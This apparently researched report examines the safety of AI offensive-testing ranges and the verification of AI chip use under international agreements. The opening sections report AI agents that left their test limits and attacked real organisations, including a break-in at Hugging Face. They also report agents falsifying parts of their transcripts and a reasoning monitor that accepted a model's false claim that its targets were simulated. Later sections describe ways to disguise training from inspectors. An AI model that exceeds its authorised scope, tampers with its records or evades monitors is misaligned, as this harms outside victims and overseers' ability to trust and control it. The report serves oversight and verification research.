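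Testers can recover some realism by copying software and web pages into the range in advance. Large online services are harder to imitate. Anthropic allows internet access for some tests, if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds the test's limits. The setup error in AISI's Zero Energy range suggests that mistakes will continue.

**Separate logins** mainly help by keeping a break-in at the range from spreading to the rest of the company. They reduce realism only a little, because the target doesn't change. But they are weak on their own. OpenAI removed the shared login from new research work on 5–6 July, and agents were back on the internet two days later.

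Anthropic now wants testers to state which targets and actions they permit, and to phrase limits as instructions. If someone leaves a connection open, "you do not have internet access" becomes false, but "You should not access the internet" still applies. Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable, since models often look for other routes when it isn't. If a test needs a real website, the tester can get the owner's agreement first. Testers can also register the web addresses of the fictional companies they use, so that they can't accidentally send a model to a real company's site.

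Instructions seem to help. After the incident, OpenAI built a new test and found that its models attacked outside infrastructure over 100 times less often when given ChatGPT's instructions and software. If those instructions also made the models worse at permitted attacks, the tests would be safer but less accurate. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. But when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. These rates are far too high for testers to rely on instructions alone.

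An ordinary safety classifier is useless for monitoring a model inside a range, because it would flag everything the model is supposed to do. The monitor has to distinguish in-scope targets from out-of-scope ones. Anthropic's new monitors can block an action before it happens, end the run and alert a person. Anthropic says they reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning are less dependable. One of Anthropic's would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's conclusion that the targets were simulated. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them, while OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The two reports may describe different records, but a monitor needs information that the model can't edit, such as network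 traffic.

Searching old records is slow even with good tools. Anthropic later widened its review to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, and a second search with Claude found only the same four incidents.

People also have to act on the alerts. At OpenAI, the alert of 27 June worked, but staff let the test continue. Under the company's new rule, teams that receive a serious alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company tuned its monitoring knowing what had happened.

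Telling victims quickly about a breach lets them change passwords and look for other damage, and it doesn't weaken the test. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to notify the first three organisations after it found the incidents. A reasonable deadline would be 24 hours from when a tester has good evidence that a run has entered someone else's system, even if the tester doesn't yet know how.

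METR wants developers to keep records of such incidents and have outsiders investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder. The OpenAI investigation was a useful start, but the researchers spent only six days at the company, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. They did not cover the May events in training or how OpenAI ran its own investigation. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It initially lasts eight weeks and allows employees to share confidential information.

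### A shared or state-run site

Developers could instead send their most dangerous tests to a single specialised site, run by the developers jointly or by a government. The site could have better isolation than each company would build alone, and its staff could stop a test without worrying about a colleague's deadline. If a test caused harm, staff at a state-run site might also be able to contact the victims faster.

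The 2026 incidents are a reason not to assume that specialists will be safer. Irregular specialises in this work, but its misunderstanding with Anthropic affected tests of four models over several months. AISI's agents attacked real organisations even though AISI is a government body.

As a hypothetical example, suppose five developers each run their own site, and each site has a 10% chance of a serious escape in a year. The chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, and an average of 0.5 developers are affected each year. If they instead share a site with a 4% chance of an escape, the average falls to 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, but a single escape could involve all five developers' models. If the shared site is no safer than the separate ones, the average stays at 0.5, but the developers are affected at the same time. A shared site therefore has to be clearly safer to justify concentrating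 the risk.

A shared site would also attract thieves and spies, because it would hold several companies' least restricted models and records of the best attacks each had produced. Developers could keep the weights on their own servers and let the site send requests to them, but each range would then need an outside connection. If a government ran the site, developers and other countries would also worry that it might use what it learned in attacks of its own. Independent oversight would help, but the host country's intelligence agencies might still have a claim on the results.

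A better compromise might be for developers to run routine tests at their own sites, away from their other research, with an outside inspector who checks the isolation and can stop a run. A shared site could then handle the few tests that need live internet access or an unusually capable model. It would hold less at any one time, and its staff would have time to check each test properly before it began.

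## Can an outsider tell what AI chips are being used for?

An inspector at a site for offensive tests already knows what its computers are for. An ordinary data centre is harder to judge, because the same chips may analyse hospital scans in the morning and satellite pictures for an army in the afternoon. Some rules already depend on what chips are used for. The US rule of November 2026, for example, exempts recommender systems.

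### Kinds of computation and purposes

An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. The numbers might represent a patient's scan, a protein or a photograph of an airfield, and the chip does the same arithmetic on all of them. Someone measuring the chip from outside may be able to distinguish kinds of computation, such as training, inference and non-AI work like weather simulation, but the measurements don't show who benefits from the result.

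Training and inference differ physically. Inference only runs data forward through the model. Training also runs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training needs about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text.

Telling training from inference could help enforce a limit on large training runs, but it helps much less with computer security, because a finished model attacks a network by inference, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in AISI's tests. Even a monitor that never confused the two would give such an attack the same label as a hospital's program for summarising patient notes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly argues that if chips are running a model capable of banned research, inspectors also have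 to check what people are asking it to do. Inference needs relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident that no banned research was happening only if they monitored virtually all the relevant clusters.

### Readings from the chip itself

The easiest evidence to collect is the chip's own readings, known as telemetry. Nvidia's chips report their power draw, temperature, memory use and similar quantities, which a cloud provider can collect without seeing a customer's program or data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether nine of these readings, taken once a second, can reveal that a chip is training a model.

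The experiment covered 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 others (the paper also gives 16), including scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Of the training workloads, 59 were disguised as something else. The experiment took 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200.

The classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. It uses patterns over time, such as how regularly the power rises and falls during 30 seconds. A simpler test based only on the balance of calculation and memory traffic would have failed, because on one chip about 35% of 286 non-training set-ups fell within the range typical of training.

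The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It identified 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work as training. It was over 99% accurate on a chip model absent from its training data, so inspectors might not need a new classifier for every chip.

As with safeguards on AI models, false alarms matter more when violations are rare. Training made up 62% of the runs in this experiment. If 100 of 10,000 readings in a data centre came from hidden training, the classifier would flag about 99 of those 100 and about 303 others, so only about a quarter of the flags would be correct. Inspectors could watch a suspicious job for longer, but that helps less if the classifier keeps making the same mistake about that kind of job. They could also demand stronger evidence before flagging anything, but they would then miss more training.

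Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier against disguises in five rounds. In each round they invented new ways to hide training, then retrained the classifier on them. They ended with 20 families of disguise. Once the classifier had seen a disguise, it caught it every time, so the more realistic test is a disguise that it has not seen:

| Disguise new to the classifier | Families | Training detected |
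|---|---|---|
| Training spread over several chips | 4 | 99.6–100% |
| Training on one chip | 14 | 59–100%, average 94% |
| Designed with inside knowledge of the classifier | 2 | 43% and 87% |

The result in the first row is the most encouraging, because large models need many chips, and chips that train together have to exchange data in ways that are hard to hide. But the largest machine in the study had eight chips, while a leading model trains on thousands. The last row suggests inspectors should keep their classifier secret, although secrecy would make it harder for outside experts to check.

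The results also depend on the readings being genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that hardware stops the operator from altering or replacing them. This assumption is fairly safe when a cloud provider monitors a customer, since the provider controls the machine, but much less safe when a foreign inspector monitors a government's own data centre, because the government controls the software that reports the readings.

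Measuring electricity at the wall socket may be a partial solution. They did this for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. Some disguises kept the rest of the computer so busy that it drew 180–230 watts on top of the chip's own power, compared with 68–80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work. This extra power showed up at the wall socket but not in the chip's readings.

### A probe on the power cable

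In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second, for five seconds at a time. An operator can change what the chip does but can't use software to rewrite the probe's recording.

The main set of recordings covers 17 language models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, plus 25 non-AI workloads. With ten recordings of each, that makes

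(17 × 4 + 25) × 10 = 930 recordings.

A classifier sorted AI chip workloads into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not seen before. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Its macro-averaged F1 score, which gives the three classes equal weight, was 0.955 out of 1. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power draw when the chip updates the model's weights, because it spends much of that time waiting for memory.

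Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 more recordings in which they disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the disguises, and 48–88% for the fourth, which hid a light form of fine-tuning among a lot of inference.

Adding a rule that looks for the brief fall in power raised that last figure to at least 98%. But the researchers wrote the rule to catch a disguise that had already beaten their classifier, so it might miss one that leaves a different trace. The rule also caused some false alarms on recordings they had held back when setting it.

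The disguises cut training speed by 28–69%, so the same training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had suggested that an operator might fool measurements like these by training just 20% slower. The newer results are better for inspectors, at least against the disguises researchers have tried. But a government that badly wanted a secret model might accept training that takes three times as long.

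The study covers one chip, and its inference recordings include only the stage at which a model reads a prompt, not the stage at which it writes an answer, which takes up much of a chatbot's working time. Inspectors would also need physical access to the chips and a way to prevent tampering with the probes. Chip readings are therefore more practical for cloud providers, while probes are better suited to agreements between governments that don't trust each other.

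### How much work can a power meter miss?

Inspectors could also estimate how much computation took place, whatever kind it was. Every operation uses energy, so they could compare a data centre's electricity use with the work its operator declared. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much extra work an operator could hide from such a comparison. They assume that the meter is accurate and tamper-proof, that the declared work took place, and that the operator controls everything else.

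The values for the symbols in the calculation come from the A100, an older Nvidia chip, doing declared work on 16-bit numbers and hidden work on 8-bit numbers. Energy per operation is in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so a trillion operations at one picojoule each use one joule.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | Length of the period that inspectors check | 10 seconds |
| *F* | The chip's top speed in the declared number format | 312 trillion operations a second |
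| *C* | Capacity, or *F* × *T* | 3,120 trillion operations |
| *D* | Declared operations | Chosen by the operator |
| *h* | Share of capacity that declared work fills, or *D* ÷ *C* | Chosen by the operator |
| *X* | Hidden operations | Unknown |
| *a*, *b* | Lowest and highest energy for a declared operation | 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules |
| *c* | Lowest energy for a hidden operation | 0.51 picojoules |
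| *O* | Lowest overhead, the energy used for everything except calculation | Cancels out |
| *W* | Gap between the lowest and highest overhead | 412 joules (41.2 watts for 10 seconds) |
| *g* | Speed of the hidden format divided by speed of the declared one | 2 |
| *β* | The most hidden work that the meter can't rule out, divided by *C* | To be calculated |

The gap between *a* and *b* exists because the energy a chip uses per operation varies. It depends partly on the numbers the chip is multiplying and on where it stores them, which a power meter can't show.

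The first limit comes from energy. The most that an honest operator could use is the declared work at its highest price plus the highest overhead:

*bD* + *O* + *W*.

A dishonest operator can hide the most by keeping everything as cheap as possible, which uses

*aD* + *cX* + *O*.

Inspectors have no reason to object unless the second total is larger than the first. The hidden work therefore passes if

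*aD* + *cX* + *O* ≤ *bD* + *O* + *W*.

Solving for *X* gives

*X* ≤ [(*b* − *a*)*D* + *W*] ÷ *c*.

Dividing both sides by *C*, and writing *h* for *D* ÷ *C*, turns this into a share of the chip's capacity:

*X* ÷ *C* ≤ *h*(*b* − *a*) ÷ *c* + *W* ÷ (*cC*).

With the A100's values, the right-hand side is about 2.14*h* + 0.26. As an operator declares more work, its energy use becomes more uncertain, and that uncertainty can hide more undeclared work.

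The second limit comes from time. The declared work takes at least *hT* seconds, which leaves at most (1 − *h*)*T* for anything else. Hidden work runs at a top speed of *gF*, so

*X* ≤ *gF*(1 − *h*)*T*.

Since *C* = *FT*, dividing by *C* gives

*X* ÷ *C* ≤ *g*(1 − *h*).

This limit falls as the operator declares more work, because less time is left. The operator has to satisfy both limits, so *β* is the smaller of the two.

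Suppose the declared work fills half the capacity, so *h* = 1/2, and the hidden work runs twice as fast, so *g* = 2. The declared work is 1,560 trillion operations and takes five seconds. In the other five seconds, the chip can do

5 × 624 trillion = 3,120 trillion

hidden operations. That equals *C*, everything the chip could have done in the declared format in the full ten seconds. The formula agrees, since 2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1.

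In this case, the operator has more than enough energy for hidden work. An honest run of the declared work could use up to 3,416 joules, while a low-energy run uses only 1,716, which frees 1,700 joules. The overhead frees another 412 joules. At 0.51 joules per trillion operations, the total is enough for about 4,140 trillion hidden operations, more than the chip has time to do.

### What the three results mean

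The operator can do slightly better by declaring a little less. The worst case for inspectors comes where the two limits meet:

2.14*h* + 0.26 = 2(1 − *h*), so *h* ≈ 0.42 and *β* ≈ 1.16.

The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit. It assumes that inspectors have confirmed the declared work's number format but know nothing else about how it ran. It also assumes that the operator can reach every favourable extreme at once, which may be impossible. The least demanding hidden operations multiply zeros and produce nothing useful. The two speeds are the manufacturer's peak figures, and with the speeds the chip reached in the tests, the limit is 0.91.

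The second figure, 0.41, is the share of capacity that Kimpson and colleagues managed to hide. They compared two ten-second runs that did the same declared work, which used 21.6% of capacity. One run also did hidden work equal to 41% of capacity, but its total energy use was close enough to the other run's to pass. The true worst case for this kind of inspection therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

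Even 0.41 may overstate the useful work that an operator could hide. The hidden operations used about 0.54 picojoules each, but Kimpson and colleagues measured at least 2.53 picojoules per operation when they ran part of a real language model on real text. At that rate, the same energy would run only about a fifth as many operations.

The lowest figure, 0.059, depends on several further conditions, each added to the ones above it:

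| What inspectors know or assume | *β* |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| They also know how much energy it took, because they repeated it under the same conditions | 0.34 |
| The hidden work costs at least as much per operation as the language-model parts tested | 0.071 |
| The chip was already running, which narrows the range of possible overhead | 0.059 |

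Most of the improvement comes from the second and third rows, and both have problems. Inspectors need to know the chip's clock speed to repeat the work under the same conditions, but they can't yet observe it reliably. Without it, *β* falls only to about 1. Kimpson and colleagues also assume that energy use on the inspectors' chips would match the operator's to within 0.05 picojoules per operation. They found differences of about that size between A100s but did not compare different kinds of chip. The third row is an assumption about what the operator is hiding, which inspectors can't check with a meter. For now, 0.059 is better treated as a research target than as a description of what inspections could achieve.

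To get a sense of scale, imagine a data centre with 10,000 A100s whose operator wants to perform 10^26 hidden operations, the old US threshold for reporting a training run. At peak speed, and if the same shares applied to the whole building, it would take

- about 320 days with *β* = 1.16,
- about 2.5 years with *β* = 0.41, and
- about 17 years with *β* = 0.059.

Kimpson and colleagues do not show that the shares would carry over. An operator could spread declared work unevenly across thousands of chips, and the meter would also measure cooling and other equipment. Fine-tuning a model for attacks would take far fewer than 10^26 operations, so even a small *β* could allow it.

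### Repeating declared work

A power meter can't confirm that the declared work took place. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check this, in which the operator keeps a register of every job its chips run. Inspectors repeat some of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. If the confirmed jobs account for nearly all the available chip time, too little is left for a large training run.

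Inspectors wouldn't have to repeat everything. Suppose that 5% of the jobs in the register are false and inspectors choose jobs at random. The chance of picking at least one false job is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64% with 20 jobs, and

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95% with 60.

A match shows that a declared job is genuine, but other jobs could still have run on the same chips. The power meter helps check for those, so the two methods are more useful together.

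Of the methods here, this one comes closest to revealing a purpose, because inspectors could look at the training data or at the questions people put to a model. That access is also the strongest objection to it, since the operator has to hand over code, and usually weights and data as well. If a hospital rented the chips, repeating one of its jobs could mean copying patient records into another building. In principle, the trusted data centre would report only whether the results matched. But Scher and Thiergart think building one might require new hardware or very strict security, because each side would have to believe that the other could not use it to steal secrets.

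They also suggest a less intrusive version, in which inspectors would read the code once while measuring the chips' power draw, then leave and continue only the measurements. A change in the pattern would be a reason to come back. This should work best for a service that runs the same model for months, because every new model or major software update would need another visit. Inspectors would have reason to record the full pattern over time, because two very different jobs can use the same total energy, as in Kimpson and colleagues' matched runs.

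### Slowing the links between chips

Inspectors could make large training runs impractical instead of working out what chips are doing. A large run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, whereas running a finished model takes far fewer. For a model with a trillion parameters, *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) assumes 8,000 racks of chips for training but estimates that a handful would be enough for inference.

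Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into "pods" of perhaps 128 chips. The chips in a pod would have fast links to one another but only a very slow link to anything outside. Inspectors could check the cables and switches on visits and watch them with cameras, without reading any code. They might also have to shield the pods, in case someone hid a radio transmitter inside.

The right limit depends on how much data each activity needs. Scher and Thiergart work this out for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. In one common method of training, each pod processes its own share of the data, then exchanges a correction for every weight with the other pods. At two bytes per correction, each exchange is

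405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes.

Llama's pods did this about every 6.2 seconds, which needs about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. For inference, a pod only has to receive and send text. At 40,000 tokens a second and 17 bits per token, it needs

40,000 × 17 ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes a second,

or about 1.5 million times less.

Newer training methods need much less communication. Researchers have made pods exchange corrections about 100 times less often, and have separately compressed the corrections by a factor of about 100. Scher and Thiergart assume that someone could combine the two, which gives the second row here:

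| Activity | Data per pod each second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes |
| Training designed for slow links | 13.1 megabytes |
| Proposed limit | 125 kilobytes |
| Text inference | 85 kilobytes |

At the proposed limit, even training that needs less communication would run about 100 times slower than it could with faster links. This estimate is rough, because the experiments behind it used models far smaller than Llama, and nobody had shown that the reductions in communication multiply. If training methods improve by another factor of 100, the limit would have to be lowered, and it is already close to what inference needs. Compressing the text would allow a lower limit, since most tokens need far fewer than 17 bits.

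Another training method gives each pod a few of the model's layers and passes intermediate results between them. This can require sending much less data than exchanging corrections for every weight. But Scher and Thiergart estimate that, under the limit, it would process only about 12.5 tokens a second, compared with 2.6 million when Meta trained Llama. Even if it became 100 times faster, it would be too slow to train a leading model.

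The limit would seriously inconvenience honest users. Loading Llama into a pod through the slow link would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest opening a fast link occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would then have to make sure nobody used it to exchange training results. Images and video are a bigger problem. A 500-megabyte scan from a hospital would take 67 minutes to reach a pod, and no other requests could use the link in the meantime.

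A single limit for every data centre would probably be a mistake. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) covers training and inference on up to 4,096 chips and reports that the point at which a slower network badly hurts performance varies substantially between workloads. Inspectors could set different limits for different jobs, but they would then need to know which job each pod was doing, and the slow links were supposed to make that unnecessary.

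Slow links also don't restrict work that fits inside one pod. At full speed, 128 H100s would need more than 12 years to perform 10^26 operations, so they are too slow to break a limit on very large training runs. But they could fine-tune an existing model to write exploits, or run a model that already writes them.

Slow links between pods still look like the most practical way to limit large training runs if governments need to do so soon. They work with existing chips and don't give inspectors access to code or weights. They are also easy to reverse, which is convenient if the rules change, but a government that decided to leave the agreement could reconnect its pods and start training.

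## How can a site be inspected when it also holds secret or commercial work?

With slow links between pods, inspectors don't have to read code, but they still have to enter the building to check the cables. If the building also holds an army's computers or a company's unreleased model, the inspectors may learn things unrelated to the agreement. An owner that has broken no rule might still keep them out for that reason.

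### Why honest governments refuse inspections

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help their own side win a war. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why deals are so rare, because an arms race costs both sides money that a deal would save, and a state could prove its good behaviour by letting inspectors look anywhere.

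A simplified version of their model shows how this can rule out a deal. Suppose country B promises not to build a weapon and country A inspects it. Compared with keeping its promise, B gains 30 if it cheats and gets away with it, and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. If *p* is the chance of being caught, cheating doesn't pay as long as

20*p* ≥ 30(1 − *p*), so *p* ≥ 60%.

Better inspections also teach A more about B's defences. Suppose the deal is worth 15 to A, while breaking it and using what the inspectors learned would be worth 20*p*. A will keep the deal only if

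20*p* ≤ 15, so *p* ≤ 75%.

Any inspections that catch between 60% and 75% of cheating satisfy both sides. If B keeps more secrets at the inspected sites, so that A's knowledge is worth 40*p*, the upper limit falls to 37.5% and no deal is possible. The numbers are invented, and the full model also includes repeated bargaining and the cost of arming, but the example preserves the model's most surprising result. If inspectors learned only whether B was cheating, there would be no upper limit, and a deal would be possible however much B stood to gain from cheating.

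The problem is worse when the banned activity is small and takes place alongside other secret work. Factories that make nuclear material are large, few and slow. Turning the material into a weapon is a smaller job that a state can do on a military base and disguise as ordinary explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman think this explains why the nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of military bases.

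Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. He had reason to fear inspections, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had something to hide.

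Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings support this account of his motives. Coe and Vaynman also claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That is much harder to establish, because the United States wanted Saddam gone for several reasons and Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that negotiators can sometimes reduce the problem. The United States first proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept the same inspections at home. The two sides later agreed on a narrower plan, which included a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted ones. By then, Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste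 and incompetence. The sensor and this change of mind came at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much the sensor helped.

The arms races in the study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure does not measure how much spending the trade-off caused, and other factors clearly matter too. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval inside a country can make an agreement possible, sometimes one with intensive inspections.

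### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Inspections would also give the visitors a chance to spy. The Americans asked for seven a year, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

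Some invented numbers show why the science could not settle the dispute. Suppose there are 20 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors choose among them at random. The chance that they visit at least one secret test is:

| Secret tests among the 20 tremors | With 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 5 | 60% | 92% |

Both offers are inadequate if a single secret test would be dangerous. Three inspections might be acceptable if a useful weapons programme needs at least five tests, because a 60% risk of exposure every year is a strong deterrent.

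The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. They never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections.

Opponents of a ban could also point to a real way of cheating, which was to muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Nobody knew how practical this was, since it depended on the rock, the digging and any other traces the work would leave. Opponents assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught.

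### Laboratories that make vaccines or weapons

Biological weapons are harder to inspect for than nuclear tests, because legal and illegal work can use the same equipment. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Soviet Union ran much of its secret weapons programme through Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation that also made medical products. A visitor to one of its sites could have found real pharmaceutical work.

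The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system, and the last major attempt to create one failed in 2001. Governments are reluctant to open laboratories because the work is often indistinguishable from legitimate research, involves commercial secrets and is easy to clear away before a visit, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*. The equipment that weapons work shares with legitimate research made a political agreement harder to reach, but Daley adds that the talks also suffered from disputes over export controls and research into defences against biological weapons.

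Members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange voluntary annual reports about their biological activities. Of the 113 countries that submitted one in the most recent count, 74 restricted who could read theirs. In September 2025, President Trump proposed an AI system to verify the convention. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests a one-year trial that would use AI to compare reports and public records without visiting any site. It warns that such a system would raise the most questions about the countries that publish the most. A government could therefore avoid attention by publishing less.

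### What an inspector sees in a shared data centre

Data centres resemble missile silos in some ways and laboratories in others. They are large, use a lot of power and are fairly easy to find. Inside, however, a hospital group, an AI developer and an army may all rent the same kind of chip. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. To check that nobody was hiding a run, an inspector would want several kinds of information, all of which have other uses:

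| What the inspector checks | What it shows about compliance | What else it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The number and type of chips | Whether any are missing from the declaration | How much computing the country could mobilise in a crisis |
| How the chips connect | Whether they could train one large model together | The developer's designs, and where sabotage would do most damage |
| When the chips are busy | Whether there is unexplained work | When the army is active, and how often the developer runs experiments |
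| Code and data | Whether the declared job is genuine | The model, patient records or military plans |

A country may resist inspections to hide a weakness. Britain resisted inspections of its forces between the world wars partly because they would have revealed dangerously low stocks of war material, and France might then have stopped relying on its protection. A government might likewise want to hide that half of its chips were broken or idle.

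Inspection could also expose the data of a site's customers. A hospital that rents chips there never agreed to an arms treaty, yet a foreign inspector with no interest in its patients' records might have to look at them to rule out a violation.

Researchers have suggested several ways to reduce these leaks:

| Approach | What the inspector learns | What could leak | What is still missing | Who might refuse |
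|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate secret work from monitored chips | A lot about the monitored site and only a chip count for the secret one | Commercial secrets at the monitored site | A reliable count of chips | Armed forces that rent commercial computing |
| Inspect in several layers | Several separate signs of what the chips are doing | Something from each layer | Trusted sensors and ways to analyse their data | Security services and AI developers |
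| Attach compliance devices to chips | Whether the chips kept to a rule | Potentially everything, if a device has a hidden flaw | A design and factory that rivals trust | Any state that distrusts the manufacturer |
| Repeat jobs in a jointly trusted data centre | Whether a declared job is genuine | Code, data and weights, if security fails | Hardware and a building that neither side can secretly alter | Armed forces and AI developers |

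### Moving secret work to another building

Governments could ban co-location, keeping monitored AI chips off military bases and out of buildings full of ordinary computers. Inspectors could then search an AI data centre thoroughly without coming across military systems, and any unexpected machine would stand out. The rule would need exceptions, because AI chips need some ordinary processors and storage to work.

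A ban on mixing military and commercial work would be expensive for an army that needs 2,000 chips in a crisis but only 200 on a normal day. The army can now rent the extra 1,800 from a commercial provider. Under the ban, it would have to buy them and leave most of them idle.

The greater difficulty is that the secret work still has to go somewhere. If inspectors can't enter the military site, it becomes the obvious place to hide a banned training run. If they can, the original problem returns. One compromise is to let each government keep a limited number of chips that nobody inspects, few enough that they couldn't break the agreement. At full 8-bit speed, one H100 performs about 6.2 × 10^22 operations a year, so the number of chips that would need a whole year to reach a limit is

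10^26 ÷ (6.2 × 10^22) ≈ 1,600 for a limit of 10^26 operations, and

10^24 ÷ (6.2 × 10^22) ≈ 16 for a limit of 10^24.

An allowance of 1,600 chips would let an army do a good deal of private work, while 16 would allow almost none. The allowance would have to shrink as chips improved, and a patient government could still break the limit by training for longer than a year. Inspectors would also have to know how many chips the country had in total, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres.

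Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose the stricter limit. Their draft would have the United States and China lead a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations and would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, many universities and hospital groups would have to move their work into monitored buildings. That would expose far more commercial work to inspectors, especially at first, when they would have continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but they consider the risk worth taking because they believe that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction. A government that doubts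 this would probably not accept the risk of leaks.

### Inspecting in layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. The proposal covers only the use of thousands of chips for months at a time, so it would not apply to most small users.

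Each layer would ideally be able to expose a violation without the others. As with the layers of security around model weights, six independent layers that each miss half of all violations would together miss only about 1.6%. But the leaks add up too. If each layer has a 5% chance of exposing an important secret, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 26%.

Governments therefore shouldn't add layers just because they can. A layer that catches little and sees a lot makes the whole system worse.

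The layers that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes and interviews, are the closest to being ready because they need no new hardware and have precedents. But they are hard to confine to one subject, since an engineer who maintains chips for both an AI developer and an army knows the secrets of both. Iraq had this problem with the officials who guarded Saddam. An interviewer could stick to agreed questions with a host-country official in the room, but the engineer would then be less likely to admit anything.

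Technical checks could reveal less of a site's secret or commercial work, but they need further development. Network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips, have to record it without giving a foreign government a copy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to fingerprint all the data that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Someone would still have to check the fingerprints against the declared work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes an environment for this check, protected by repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical monitoring.

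Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Their working paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been through formal peer review, is better evidence of what researchers should build than of what would work. They call the layers largely independent, but one government may control the building, the power supply and the staff's careers, in which case a state that can get around one layer is more likely to get around the others.

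### Devices that report only compliance

A compliance device would automate much of an inspector's work. In the best-known design, a small "guarantee processor" sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. It could compare the chip's memory with the declared job and report only whether they match. If someone opened the case, the device could destroy the chip. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

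The device observes nearly everything the chip does, so both governments have to trust it completely. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that existing commercial designs would be good enough. Manufacturers build them quickly and to withstand less serious threats, and a rival would worry about hidden weaknesses. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

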